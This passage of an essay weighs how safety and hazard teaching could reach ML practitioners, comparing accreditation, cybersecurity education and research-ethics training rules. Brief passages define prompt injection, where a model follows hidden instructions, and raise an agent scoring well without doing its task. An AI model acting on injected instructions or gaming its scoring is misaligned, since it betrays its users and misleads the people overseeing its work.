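A rough calculation shows how these gaps combine. Let d be the share of practitioners who have a computing degree, a the share of those degrees that came from an accredited programme, and t the share of those programmes' graduates who learned hazard analysis in earnest, and not from one token lecture. The share that the rule reaches is

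reach = d × a × t

With the invented values d = 0.6, a = 0.3 and t = 0.5, reach is 0.09, or 9 per cent.

The web developer surveys give a measured value for d of about 0.55. No survey asks developers whether their degree was accredited, so a = 0.3 remains a guess. American universities award a little over 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing each year. If 30 per cent of those were accredited, ABET's 600 or so computing programmes would need to average about 50 graduates a year, or more for the American ones, since some of the 600 are abroad. That could be roughly right for the United States, but only a fifth of the CSS respondents who named their country lived there, and the accredited share elsewhere depends on bodies such as BCS in Britain.

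The value of t is also a guess, since no ABET computing criterion requires hazard analysis. As a pessimistic comparison, 11 per cent of chemical engineering departments in the Texas A&M survey required process safety before the hazards clause. If computing departments did no better, reach would be 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.11, or about 2 per cent.

If we keep 0.5 as the guess for t, the starting point is about 8 per cent. The table shows what different reforms would add.

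| Reform | d | a | t | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Every practitioner takes a computing degree | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Every accredited department teaches hazards in earnest | 0.55 | 0.3 | 1 | 17% |
| Every computing degree is accredited | 0.55 | 1 | 0.5 | 28% |
| Both of the last two | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 55% |

Wider accreditation helps most because the guess for a is the lowest of the three numbers. But even if every computing department were accredited and taught the subject well, 45 per cent of practitioners would not receive that teaching. In American medicine d is close to 1 but a is nearer 0.75, because about a quarter of practising doctors graduated from foreign medical schools. Most of them still complete an American residency, so rules on hospital training reach nearly the whole profession. Chemical engineering is much closer to medicine than to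 ML on this measure, so a short clause could affect nearly every new American graduate in the subject.

The calculation underestimates how many practitioners know something about hazards, because it leaves out people who learn about them even though no rule requires it, such as students at an unaccredited department whose lecturers teach the subject because they care about it. It also covers web developers, and the numbers for ML engineers could be different.

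In another respect the calculation is too generous, because a new rule affects only new graduates. Of the 3,645 people who told State of CSS how long they had worked as developers, only 322, or 9 per cent, had less than five years' experience. If the rule had applied to everyone who started work in the past five years and reached 8 per cent of them, it would have influenced fewer than one in a hundred of today's developers. Chemical engineering also had to wait for its older engineers to retire, but its methods change more slowly, and a young engineer could learn from colleagues who had been doing hazard analysis since the 1990s.

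### If the danger is concentrated

A handful of companies and laboratories build the most powerful AI systems, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If most of the severe risk comes from these organizations, a course that reached a few thousand of their staff could do more good than one that reached a million web developers.

The argument can be put in the same terms. Let w be the share of total risk that comes from frontier developers, f the share of their technical staff who have learned hazard analysis, and g the share among everyone else. Reach weighted by risk is then

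w × f + (1 − w) × g

Suppose f and g both start at 0.08 and a training programme for frontier staff raises f to 0.5. Weighted reach then rises from 8 per cent to about 42 per cent if w is 0.8, but only to about 16 per cent if w is 0.2. These values are invented, but they show that the strength of the argument depends mostly on w, and people who disagree about AI risk disagree about w. Someone who worries mainly about loss of control will put w near 1, while someone who worries about lending decisions or faulty medical tools will put it much lower, because smaller companies and university teams build many of those systems. The makers of the Covid-19 tools that Sharma describes, for example, were not frontier developers.

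The argument supports teaching safety to frontier staff but gives little reason to do it through accreditation. Many frontier researchers trained at universities or on degrees that ABET does not cover, so a new ABET clause might barely change f. Half of Anthropic's technical staff arrived without ML experience, so even an excellent safety component in every ML course would have missed many of them. Employers could reach all frontier staff in a week, and courses and fellowships outside universities could reach some of them earlier.

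Advanced degrees are also poor evidence that someone knows about hazards. A doctorate in ML trains a student to research one question, and the student may never have had to ask how a system could hurt anyone. Knowing about hazards may not be enough either. A course might have helped the OpenAI team that saw early signs of the Hugging Face attack recognise the danger, but somebody would still have had to pass on the warning.

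### When AI writes the code

The calculations so far count only people, but AI systems now do much of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind the second.

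Other developers report a similar change on a smaller scale. In a survey described in *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), 7,258 web developers estimated that AI wrote 56 per cent of their code on average, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. The survey's organisers acknowledge, in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that a survey about AI is more likely to attract developers who already use it.

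A company could write its safety rules into a model's instructions and have another model check the results, which might reduce the number of people who need safety education. Anthropic already has Claude review every proposed change to its code. When the company tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, but it would have missed the rest. Catching a bug is also easier than noticing that a correctly written system will harm someone.

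It seems more likely that the people who remain will matter more. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even so, an engineer who never thinks about a particular hazard can now fail to guard against it in far more code. Once AI-written code is as good as people's, Anthropic expects people to stop writing code and only review it, and thinks their review could then slow down AI development. A company in that position would be tempted to review less carefully.

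Research is changing in the same direction. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored them by how much they closed the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The human researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

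Hazard training would help with work such as writing scoring rules. A student who had studied the Hugging Face attack would know to ask how an agent could get a high score without doing the task.

It is less clear how people will learn to make such judgements. Anthropic says careers there typically start with narrow tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button, and move towards deciding which problems are worth solving. Claude is best at the narrow tasks, so new engineers may lose the practice that taught older ones what goes wrong. One Anthropic employee said that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

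A 2026 JetBrains survey of 28,945 developers provides suggestive evidence on this point. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, gives some of the results by experience. Among developers with one or two years' experience, 60 per cent thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47 per cent of those with sixteen years or more. The beginners may be right, since their own code is probably worse, or they may be less able to spot flaws in the AI's code. More experienced developers were also more likely to give AI agents specifications and ways to check their work. Of all respondents, 58 per cent spent more time reviewing what AI had produced.

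Developers appear to know that checking AI's work is the important part. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of about 30,900 people, nearly half said they trusted AI when they could verify its work, and only 6.6 per cent trusted it with important decisions. A course for people who mostly review AI's work would need fewer exercises in building models and more in finding faults in them. An instructor could give students an AI-written model that decides which emergency patients need a doctor first, show them that it is 95 per cent accurate, and ask which patients it would fail.

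## How is safety taught in fields with changing hazards and no licence?

Programmers have long had to check code for faults that attackers could exploit. Cybersecurity, the protection of computer systems from attack, resembles ML in that attackers find new methods every year, many programmers taught themselves, and nobody needs a general licence to write or defend software. Research ethics, which covers the treatment of study participants and honesty about results, has no licence either, but American researchers must train in it before they can receive certain kinds of public money, whatever degree they hold.

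### Federal money for security teaching

In 1999 the US National Security Agency (NSA) began designating universities that met its standards for teaching cybersecurity. It wanted to ease a staff shortage in the intelligence agencies, according to CAE Community's *The National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity (NCAE-C) Program's History*, and seven universities had qualified by that May. By June 2020, NSA's *CAE-Cybersecurity Designated Institutions and Resource Centers* (2020) listed 303 institutions in the cyber defence programme and 21 in the more specialised cyber operations programme. The CAE Community website now gives a total of over 400.

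Universities join because designation lets them compete for federal grants and apply to the National Science Foundation's Scholarship for Service programme, which pays students' costs in return for government work after they graduate. ABET can offer a computing department little beyond its approval.

Designation has probably increased the supply of security specialists, but it is little evidence about other programmers. CSET's *Building the Cybersecurity Workforce Pipeline* assessed the programme by the certificates and degrees that designated institutions award, which don't measure whether graduates write safer code. The standards apply to security programmes, so a university can hold the designation while its computer science students graduate without a security course. A newer designation for Cyber AI may have the same problem. Only universities that already hold a designation in cyber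 defence or cyber operations can apply, so it will probably reach security students before ML students.

### Degrees and certificates for specialists

ABET has had criteria for cybersecurity degrees since 2018. Students need at least 45 credit hours of computing and security, covering eight areas that include the protection of stored data, the development of software that keeps its security properties, and the effects of security on society. These criteria are far more detailed about hazards than those for AI degrees, but only a minority of the roughly 600 computing programmes ABET accredits are in cybersecurity, and most programmers take other degrees.

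Certificates are open to people without a suitable degree. More than 150,000 people hold the best-known one, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional. Candidates must pass an exam and have five years' experience, or four with a relevant degree. Holders must complete 120 hours of further learning every three years, which suits a field with changing hazards better than a degree that never needs renewing.

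Demand for security certificates comes from employers. In the mid-2000s the US Defense Department began to require approved certificates for its security staff, and many companies ask for them too. But these certificates are mainly for people who defend networks and manage risk. A programmer who writes a hospital's booking system rarely needs one, and there is little evidence on whether holders write safer code.

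### What other programmers learn

In 2016 CloudPassage, a company that sold security products, examined the undergraduate computer science programmes at 121 American universities. *The Shocking Data Security Gap in Computer Science Education* (Bertram, 2016) reported that none of the ten highest-ranked programmes required a security course and only three of the top fifty did. Of all 121, only the University of Alabama required three or more security courses.

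Jack Cable made a similar count as a student in 2019 and found that 23 of the top 24 universities let computer science students graduate without a security course. In 2024, when he was an adviser at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), he wrote in *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce* that the figure was still 23 of 24. His school-by-school list, *Security requirements for computer science degrees*, last active in November 2024, shows a requirement at only one of the top twenty.

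These counts probably exaggerate the gap. CloudPassage had an interest in finding one, and Cable's entry for Carnegie Mellon links to the curriculum for students admitted in 2017, so he may not have rechecked every school. Counting courses also misses security lectures within other courses, such as operating systems, just as the Texas A&M survey could miss hazards taught in a reactor course.

Since the CloudPassage study, ABET has begun requiring every accredited computing degree to cover security, starting with the 2019–20 reviews, and the current wording adds privacy. But the criteria for computer science add nothing more specific, and the rule does not apply to departments without accreditation. Many departments still present security as optional. Tufts University's *Undergraduate Focus Area* (2026), for example, lists an introductory security course among the requirements beyond the computer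 science core for students who choose to focus on security.

In September 2023 CISA asked computing lecturers why so little had changed. They said that the field treats security as a specialism like graphics, that lecturers trained under the same system and often know little about security, and that companies do not look for it when hiring software developers. Cable reported that their suggested remedies included adding security to the accreditation of computer science degrees and providing more teaching materials. CISA was also considering adding security requirements to the NSA designation, which would use federal money to influence what universities teach.

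Cybersecurity has degrees, certificates and well-paid jobs for specialists, while most people who write software can leave the subject to them. ML could easily develop the same way, with AI safety staff in one team and model builders in another, which is the division Russell warned against.

### Lists and contests

Some security teaching reaches ordinary programmers, including those who never went to university. Since 2003 volunteers at OWASP, a non-profit foundation, have published a free list of the ten most serious risks in web applications, revised every few years. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a free yearly list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. Nobody knows how many programmers have studied these lists, but some customers have given companies a reason to teach the material. The payment card companies, for instance, require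 firms that write their own software for handling card data to train the developers in secure coding every year.

The lists change less than news of attacks might suggest. SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form, became public knowledge in 1998. Programmers have known how to prevent it for most of the time since, but it was still third on MITRE's list in 2024. A short list can therefore stay useful for decades, even in a field known for changing threats, but publishing it does not make programmers act on it.

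OWASP extended the idea to ML in 2023 with a list for applications built on large language models. The top entry is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them. The list is more useful to developers who add a chatbot to a shop's website than to people who train the underlying model, because it covers mistakes that the developers can correct themselves.

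Contests teach security through practice, and they attract players with prizes and the chance to impress employers. In 2013 Carnegie Mellon ran picoCTF, an online game for American secondary-school pupils in which players broke into deliberately weak programs. About 2,000 teams entered, and pupils voluntarily played for an average of 12 hours. However, pupils who enjoy breaking into programs do not necessarily learn to write secure ones.

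### Do trained programmers write safer code?

The evidence is thin and mostly discouraging. Yasemin Acar and colleagues gave 307 programmers the same security-related tasks in *Security Developer Studies with GitHub Users* (2017). Programmers who reported a background in security did not write significantly safer code than those who reported none, although years of programming experience did make a difference. The participants described their own backgrounds and the tasks were short, so the study does not rule out that a good course helps.

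Students who know about a hazard may still not guard against it unless someone asks them to. In laboratory studies in 2017 and 2018, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn asked computer science students to build the registration system for a social network. None stored users' passwords securely unless the researchers explicitly asked them to. Many later said they would have stored them securely for a real company. Under ABET's computing standard, students must meet a given set of requirements, and these students did. Instructors who want students to consider hazards may have to include hazards in the marking scheme for every project.

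Daniel Votipka and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make*, analysed 94 programs from a contest in which teams built software and then attacked one another's work. Although the entrants had some grounding in security, 78 per cent of the programs contained a weakness caused by misunderstanding a security concept, while 21 per cent contained a simple slip. A lecture warning students about simple slips would therefore have addressed the less common problem.

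No study seems to have followed graduates to see whether a compulsory security course reduced the number of weaknesses in their later work. Cable argued that any developer with basic security knowledge could have stopped many attacks. That is plausible for SQL injection, but the argument is based on the kinds of weakness that attackers use, not on measurements of what teaching achieves.

### Training as a condition of research money

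In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The following May the US health secretary announced several measures to strengthen oversight of medical research. Within days the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, announced a new requirement. From 1 October 2000, investigators seeking NIH funding for research on people would need education in protecting them, according to the policy text reproduced by the federal Office of Research Integrity (ORI). The requirement took effect thirteen months after Gelsinger's death, a much shorter delay than that between T2 and the hazards clause. It applied to researchers already at work as well as to newcomers.

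Whether the rule applies to a person depends on their role in the study. NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions for the Requirement for Education* (2008) extended it to everyone who designs or conducts the research, including staff at partner institutions. A statistician with no medical training must take the course if she helps design the trial. The university certifies shortly before the award that everyone has completed the training. NIAID's *Human Subjects Research Training SOP*, the procedure at NIH's institute for infectious diseases, applies the rule even to low-risk studies that are exempt from some of the usual regulations.

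Most such studies also need approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that judges whether a study treats its participants ethically. NIH's *Reminder of Requirement for Certification of IRB Approval* (February 2026) repeats that NIH needs proof of this approval and that work with participants may not begin until the approval is final. The University of California, San Francisco, warns its researchers that NIH may withhold the award, or pay it but forbid work with participants until the proof arrives. Many boards also refuse to approve a study until its staff have completed training.

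Federal officials can also punish a whole institution. After a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001, they suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The risk of such a suspension gives universities good reason to check training records.

Public funders also require training in the responsible conduct of research, which covers topics such as plagiarism, authorship and data handling. NIH requires it for people on many of its training and career grants. Ohio State University tells its researchers that the teaching must fit their discipline and include significant face-to-face contact. The National Science Foundation has required universities to train the students and postdoctoral researchers on its grants since 2010, and it extended the requirement to senior staff in 2023. Many American doctoral students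 in ML work on those grants, so funders can already reach students whom ABET cannot.

Funders can also add new subjects. In May 2026 NIH began to require senior researchers to train in research security, which deals with theft and foreign interference. *NIH Research Security Training Requirements* (2026), a notice from Washington University in St. Louis, listed three other federal funders that already did so. According to the University of Minnesota's *NIH Policy Updates*, researchers must certify that they have completed the training within the previous twelve months, and then their institution certifies it too. This process does not require a licence or an accredited degree, and a funder could use it to require AI safety training from everyone on an ML grant.

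### What the training achieves

Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training*, combined 75 results from 30 studies of courses on responsible research. They compared trained people with an untrained group, with their own earlier scores, or both. Their measure was Hedges' g, which for two groups is

g = J × (M₁ − M₀) / s

Here M₁ and M₀ are the average scores with and without training, s is the standard deviation of the scores, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.5 means the average trained person scores higher than about 69 per cent of untrained people.

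| What the tests measured | g | 95% confidence interval | Results | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of rules and concepts | 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.79 | 28 | 1,086 |
| Judgement about ethical problems | 0.41 | 0.25 to 0.56 | 23 | 803 |
| Noticing ethical problems | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 13 | 407 |
| Attitudes | 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.77 | 6 | 184 |
| Behaviour | 0.69 | 0.36 to 1.03 | 5 | 121 |
| All outcomes | 0.52 | 0.43 to 0.61 | 75 | 2,601 |

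The high figure for behaviour comes from only five results and 121 people, and it includes what people planned to do and how confident they felt about it. The estimate for judgement falls to 0.33 after a correction for studies that probably went unpublished, and studies without a control group may have overstated the gains in knowledge. An earlier meta-analysis, which Katsarov and colleagues cite, found the same pattern, with an effect of 0.78 on knowledge but only 0.25 on moral judgement.

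A course's teaching method seems to matter more than its length. Courses that asked students to imagine handling a real problem, including the pressures and emotions involved, improved judgement by 0.63. Courses that only discussed cases intellectually improved it by 0.13, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. So a lecturer using the Hugging Face attack would do better to have students play the team that saw the early signs, and decide whether to halt the tests as a deadline approaches, than to hold a seminar on who was to blame.

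Compulsory courses taught knowledge less effectively than voluntary courses outside the curriculum. Their effect was about 0.3 lower after the researchers adjusted for other differences, perhaps because volunteers were keener. Making a course compulsory had no clear effect on judgement. These results weaken the case for mandatory safety courses, although voluntary courses don't reach people who choose not to attend.

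Other researchers are less optimistic. *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online* (2024) describes the effect that most studies find as "modest at best", though it notes signs of improvement. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* (2019) found no support for its method of discouraging bad practice, which if anything seemed to encourage people to rationalise it. It also cites evidence that training can make people overconfident about handling ethical problems, and suggests that changing research institutions might work better than reforming individuals.

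Critics have long complained that the training is a formality. Researchers often click through online modules and answer multiple-choice questions, and the certificate records only that they finished. The rules make this easy. According to *Frequently Asked Questions From Applicants*, the human-subjects policy lets each institution decide how often people must retrain, and at NIAID one certification lasts for the whole award. NIH checks that the training happened but not what anyone learned. Funders can demand more, as NIH does with face-to-face teaching on training grants, but that is harder to arrange for every member of every research team.

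### Who controls entry to machine learning?

Public funders have power over researchers who need their money. Some ML researchers do, but the companies that train the most powerful models raise their own. A rule for grant holders would reach many doctoral students before companies hired them, but it would miss a physicist who goes straight to Anthropic from a doctorate without public funding.

Ethics approval would cover even less of the field. Federal rules define research on human subjects roughly as work that involves interacting with living people or using identifiable private information about them. Training a model on public text usually falls outside that definition. The rules also apply mainly to federally funded research and to the testing of drugs and medical devices, so companies can run many experiments on their customers without an ethics board's approval. In 2012, Facebook altered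 the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether other people's emotions affected what those users posted. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, said its board had not needed to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself.

Even when an institutional review board does review an ML project, federal rules tell it not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge the study produces. The board would ask whether volunteers who tested a hacking model had consented, but not what might happen once other people could use the model.

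Stanford University has required a review of risks to society before releasing some of its own AI grants. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) describes how applicants wrote about their project's risks and how they would reduce them, and received the money only after a panel had reviewed the statement. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and 58 per cent of the researchers who responded to a survey said that the process had influenced the design of their project. This is the closest match in ML to research ethics rules, but it worked because Stanford controlled the money, and it tested people's plans rather than their training.

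Cybersecurity has no single gatekeeper for programmers either, but the Defense Department controls jobs that security specialists want, and the card companies control a payment system that shops need. ML has no equally broad requirement. Some conferences ask authors about the ethics of their work, but a company can sell a model without publishing a paper. Large customers may have more influence. A hospital or bank could refuse to buy from a supplier whose engineers had no safety training, as the card companies effectively do with secure coding.

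### Failures that people can see

Computer security failures often become public because somebody outside the company has a reason to reveal them. Researchers want credit for the weaknesses they find, and public catalogues recorded more than 40,000 new ones in 2024. All fifty American states also require companies to tell people when certain personal data about them leaks. Lecturers therefore have many real cases to teach from, and students can repeat many of the attacks on a laptop.

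The failures behind research ethics rules were harder to see. The Tuskegee study ran for forty years before a newspaper exposed it. When officials tightened training rules in 2000, they were responding to a small number of shocking cases rather than a national count of bad outcomes. Much bad practice, such as leaving out inconvenient data, is never discovered, which is one reason researchers struggle to measure whether training changes behaviour.

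Some ML failures are easier to notice than others. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and disclosed it, much as a company would after any other break-in. A patient whom a hospital's model wrongly ranks as low priority may never learn that a model was involved. Finding fairness and reliability failures of this sort requires someone to collect records and look for patterns, and few organisations have a reason to publish what they find.

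A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The reporting may help officials, but lecturers need the details of what went wrong.

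## What will universities adopt without being required to?

Chemical engineering lecturers could get free safety teaching materials about twenty years before ABET required them to teach hazards. Chemical companies paid for some of these materials because they wanted graduates who understood process safety. ML lecturers can now find free courses and textbooks on AI safety, and the chemical engineers' experience gives some idea of how many lecturers will use them.

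### Ready-made lessons for chemical engineers

Around 1990 AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety published a book of safety homework problems for courses throughout the degree, and gave away the student copies and the solutions. In 1992 it launched the Safety and Chemical Engineering Education programme (SAChE). Ford and colleagues report that SAChE grew from 37 member institutions to more than 100 and developed 70 teaching modules, some for particular courses and others on single topics or past accidents.

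The Center also had to win over lecturers, many of whom had never worked in a chemical plant. Louvar's 2008 paper *Safety and Chemical Engineering Education* described annual workshops at which about 25 lecturers toured a plant with specialists. The Center and its industrial sponsors paid for everything except travel. Students could earn certificates to list on their CVs and win small prizes for the safest design projects. Louvar, the Center's consultant for SAChE, thought detailed training was industry's job. He wanted students to learn a little about safety at a time throughout the degree, so they would start work already thinking about it.

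These arrangements made adoption easy. Lecturers did not have to write the lesson, pay for it or become experts, and departments did not have to find credit hours for a new course because a module fitted inside an existing one.

Even so, only a few hundred students a year were taking SAChE courses before an overhaul in 2016, according to AIChE's *SAChE Celebrates 30 Years of Advancing Safety Education* (2022). Members of the Center's advisory board had complained that new recruits knew too little about process safety. AIChE's foundation then turned the slides and quizzes into interactive online lessons, with seed money from Chevron and later support from companies such as Dow. By January 2022, students had earned more than 216,000 certificates, 765 universities were taking part, and more than 700 lecturers had attended workshops.

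ABET's hazards clause came into force a few years before the overhaul, so it may explain some of this growth. But the United States has only about 180 chemical engineering departments, so most of the 765 universities are probably abroad, where the clause has much less influence. The certificates are weaker evidence of what departments do, because students can complete the modules on their own.

With free materials available but no rule, 21 per cent of the 102 American departments that replied to the 2006 Texas A&M survey required a process safety course, Ford and colleagues report. The Chemical Safety Board gives a lower figure of 11 per cent, which Klein and Davis also quote in *Conservation of Life as a Unifying Theme for Process Safety*. That figure seems to count every department that did not reply as having no requirement, since both percentages come to about twenty departments. Using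 the higher figure raises the earlier pessimistic estimate of the share of ML practitioners a rule would reach from about 2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

After fourteen years of SAChE, about a fifth of the departments that replied required a course in process safety. The share was 27 per cent in 2012 (soon after the clause), 37 per cent in 2014 and 44 per cent in 2023. Different departments answered each time. More than half of the people who replied in 2023 taught process safety themselves, so that year's figure may be too high.

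Many departments taught hazards inside other courses, and they did better at this before the clause than at teaching separate safety courses. In 2010, 74 per cent of departments in one survey covered safety and runaway reactions in their reactor courses, but only 25 per cent covered the broader topic of reactivity hazards. By 2020, 68 per cent of reactor courses covered reactivity hazards. Lecturers seem to have taken up runaway reactions without being required to, perhaps because the T2 explosion was recent, while teaching on reactivity hazards spread mostly after the clause.

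### Two departments that went further

The chemical engineering department at the University of Minnesota Duluth had 11 teaching staff and 216 undergraduates. Its students learn early that mass and energy are conserved, and use both principles in nearly every calculation. The department added a third principle, "conservation of life", to put safety on the same level. Davis, who headed the department, and Klein, who worked on process safety at the chemical company DuPont, describe the teaching in *Implementing Conservation of Life Across the Curriculum*. One of its four goals was to need as few resources as possible.

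The department consulted its industrial advisory board several times and decided against a separate course. *Integrating Chemical Process Safety into a Chemical Engineering Curriculum*, by Davis, Xie and colleagues, explains that the staff did not know what to remove to make room for one. Instead, they wrote eight safety outcomes, such as identifying hazards, and matched SAChE modules to the core courses. Students also made safety training videos and had to include inherently safe design in their final projects. *Implementing conservation of life across the curriculum* notes that the staff had significant industry experience, including training in process safety. Few other departments have this advantage.

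Northeastern University had a larger department, with 36 teaching staff and 534 undergraduates. Several lecturers started the effort to add process safety to its courses, and two who already knew the subject helped the others rewrite theirs. According to Carter, in *Integrating Chemical Process Safety across the Curriculum*, 14 instructors built eight learning outcomes into eight core courses. The department also added measurable teaching goals to its annual staff reviews and started a yearly teaching retreat.

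In *Never Give Safety a Day Off* (2023), Carter and Davis reported that safety teaching had lasted ten years at Minnesota Duluth and five at Northeastern. They advised departments to write a safety outcome into every chemical engineering syllabus, so that lecturers are accountable for it. They thought relying on a single safety course was the least effective approach, because students fail to connect it with the rest of their engineering.

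The 2023 survey gives some reason to doubt this. Departments that taught safety only within other courses expected less of their students than departments with a required safety course, and departments that did both expected the most. The survey recorded lecturers' expectations rather than students' results, but Carter and Davis were also judging their own departments.

Minnesota Duluth analyzed its teaching methods and found that discussions and problem-solving in class worked best, while SAChE modules that students took on their own worked least well. The form of teaching that is easiest to adopt may therefore be the weakest. The University of Massachusetts Lowell combines the two approaches. Its final-year students must complete the basic SAChE modules, and their design course includes a two-hour exercise in which they search a process for ways it could go wrong (*Incorporation of Safety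 Instruction into the Chemical Engineering Undergraduate Curriculum*, 2022).

Neither Minnesota Duluth nor Northeastern shows what a department would do without a rule. Davis and colleagues say that annual accreditation work helps sustain their teaching. Carter warned that a department that didn't teach the mandated safety content could lose accreditation, and with it millions of dollars a year in tuition. Enthusiasts started the teaching at Northeastern, but they could point to the accreditation clause when they needed their colleagues' cooperation.

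Other lecturers still find the subject hard to fit in. In the 2023 survey, 24 people whose departments had no required course mentioned this problem, and one said the department was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. Another wrote that most students find process safety "boring" and that few staff want to teach it. Daniel Crowl, who co-wrote the leading textbook, said complaints about finding staff had not changed since 1990. More than a third of departments required no SAChE modules, although the modules were free.

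### What machine learning lecturers can use

ML lecturers can also borrow a good deal. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) compared courses at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and several other institutions. The university courses mostly combined how models work, safety topics such as resistance to attack, and practice in testing models. At Berkeley, students ran the course. The courses they found in Japan leaned towards ethics and gave less time to technical practice.

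The comparison covers only examples, so it can't show how common such courses are. Its ratings are also rough. The text describes coding projects in which Princeton's students repeat or extend safety research, but the table rates the course's technical practice as "limited".

The best-known free course is the ML Safety Course, which Dan Hendrycks created at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It begins with accident models from safety engineering, then teaches four kinds of work: making models withstand attacks and unusual events, monitoring them for hazards, giving them the right goals, and reducing wider risks such as cyberattacks. Hendrycks later wrote a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which is free online and adds chapters on ethics and governance.

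An engineer from the oil and gas industry took the course soon after its release in 2022 and published a critical review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. The reviewer had never worked in ML but knew industrial safety, and valued the course's systematic approach. The main complaint was that its parts did not fit together. The course introduced STAMP, the accident model behind Leveson's method of hazard analysis, but never applied it. The reviewer suspected this was because there had not yet been a large AI accident to investigate. A lecturer today could apply STAMP to the Hugging Face attack.

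The reviewer also could not tell what hazard the course was trying to address. Many examples dealt with image classifiers, and the reviewer found it hard to see how the techniques would work on more powerful systems. Thomas Woodside, who helped create the course, agreed with this point but said the examples still showed what kind of work was needed. He rejected the criticism that making a classifier more robust just makes it better, saying that robust models tend to be less accurate.

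The reviewer wanted a fuller argument that ML could cause a catastrophe. A commenter replied that some students only care about the technical content, and that a long argument about catastrophe could put them off or make them less likely to recommend the course. A lecturer whose colleagues have to approve the syllabus must also decide how much of that argument to include.

Universities have adopted some of this material. *AI Safety Courses*, a list from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), includes a course based on the centre's free textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, which a master's programme at two of France's elite colleges has run twice. The more recent run had seven two-hour sessions and a project. Most of the other courses on the list are bootcamps and discussion groups outside degree programmes.

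The ML textbooks and full sets of lectures help people who have already decided to teach a course on AI safety. SAChE also helped lecturers who had only one class to spare, by giving them a lesson and a quiz for a course they were already teaching. This difference probably matters more than the quality of the materials. Fogler and Hirshfield (2021) describe how the University of Michigan did the same with a website of safety modules for every core chemical engineering course, because the curriculum had virtually no free credit hours. An ML version might offer one class on the rule of three for a course on model testing, and another on attacks for a course on language models. Chemical companies paid for SAChE's overhaul after they noticed gaps in their recruits' knowledge, and AI companies may have little reason to pay until they notice similar gaps.

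### A seven-week course in Japan

Tan and colleagues also report on a course they taught in 2024 at a private Japanese university of science and engineering. It was an elective for master's and doctoral students, and exchange students could join. The class met for three and a half hours on seven Wednesday mornings, which the university treated as a full semester.

The first two weeks covered ML itself, from basic prediction to models that generate text and images. Students then studied how a model can learn the wrong goal, how people can oversee it and how attackers can make it ignore its instructions. Outside speakers gave three talks. The 35 students worked in seven groups and did not have to write code. Each group's final project, worth half the marks, was a plan for handling the risks of a chosen topic. The group had to specify who might be harmed, how to test for the harm and what would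 count as success.

At the end, 19 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. Sixteen said they had at least partly achieved the aim of learning to reason about ethics and safety, and two said they had not at all. Overall satisfaction was similar. One group's project became a workshop paper at ICLR, a leading ML conference.

The questionnaire measured what students thought they had learned. Tan and colleagues did not test students before and after the course or have anyone mark the final reports blind, and they acknowledge that satisfied students may have been more likely to reply. If none of the 16 students who did not reply benefited, fewer than half of the class did. Some students asked for demonstrations with real code and fewer guest lectures. A lecturer copying the course would need no special computers, but would have to find speakers and recruit students with room for an elective.

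### What the curriculum guidelines ask for

The ACM and its partners publish guidelines for computer science degrees about once a decade. The 2023 edition, which the ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), recommends 270 hours of core teaching. AI gets 12 of those hours, up from none in the 2013 edition (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.*). Society, ethics and the profession get 18 hours.

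The 12 hours of AI must cover five topics, including search, ML, and the applications of AI and their effects on society. The last covers issues such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, but it can get only a few hours. A department could follow the guidelines closely without teaching anyone to analyse a hazard or to work out what passing every test proves.

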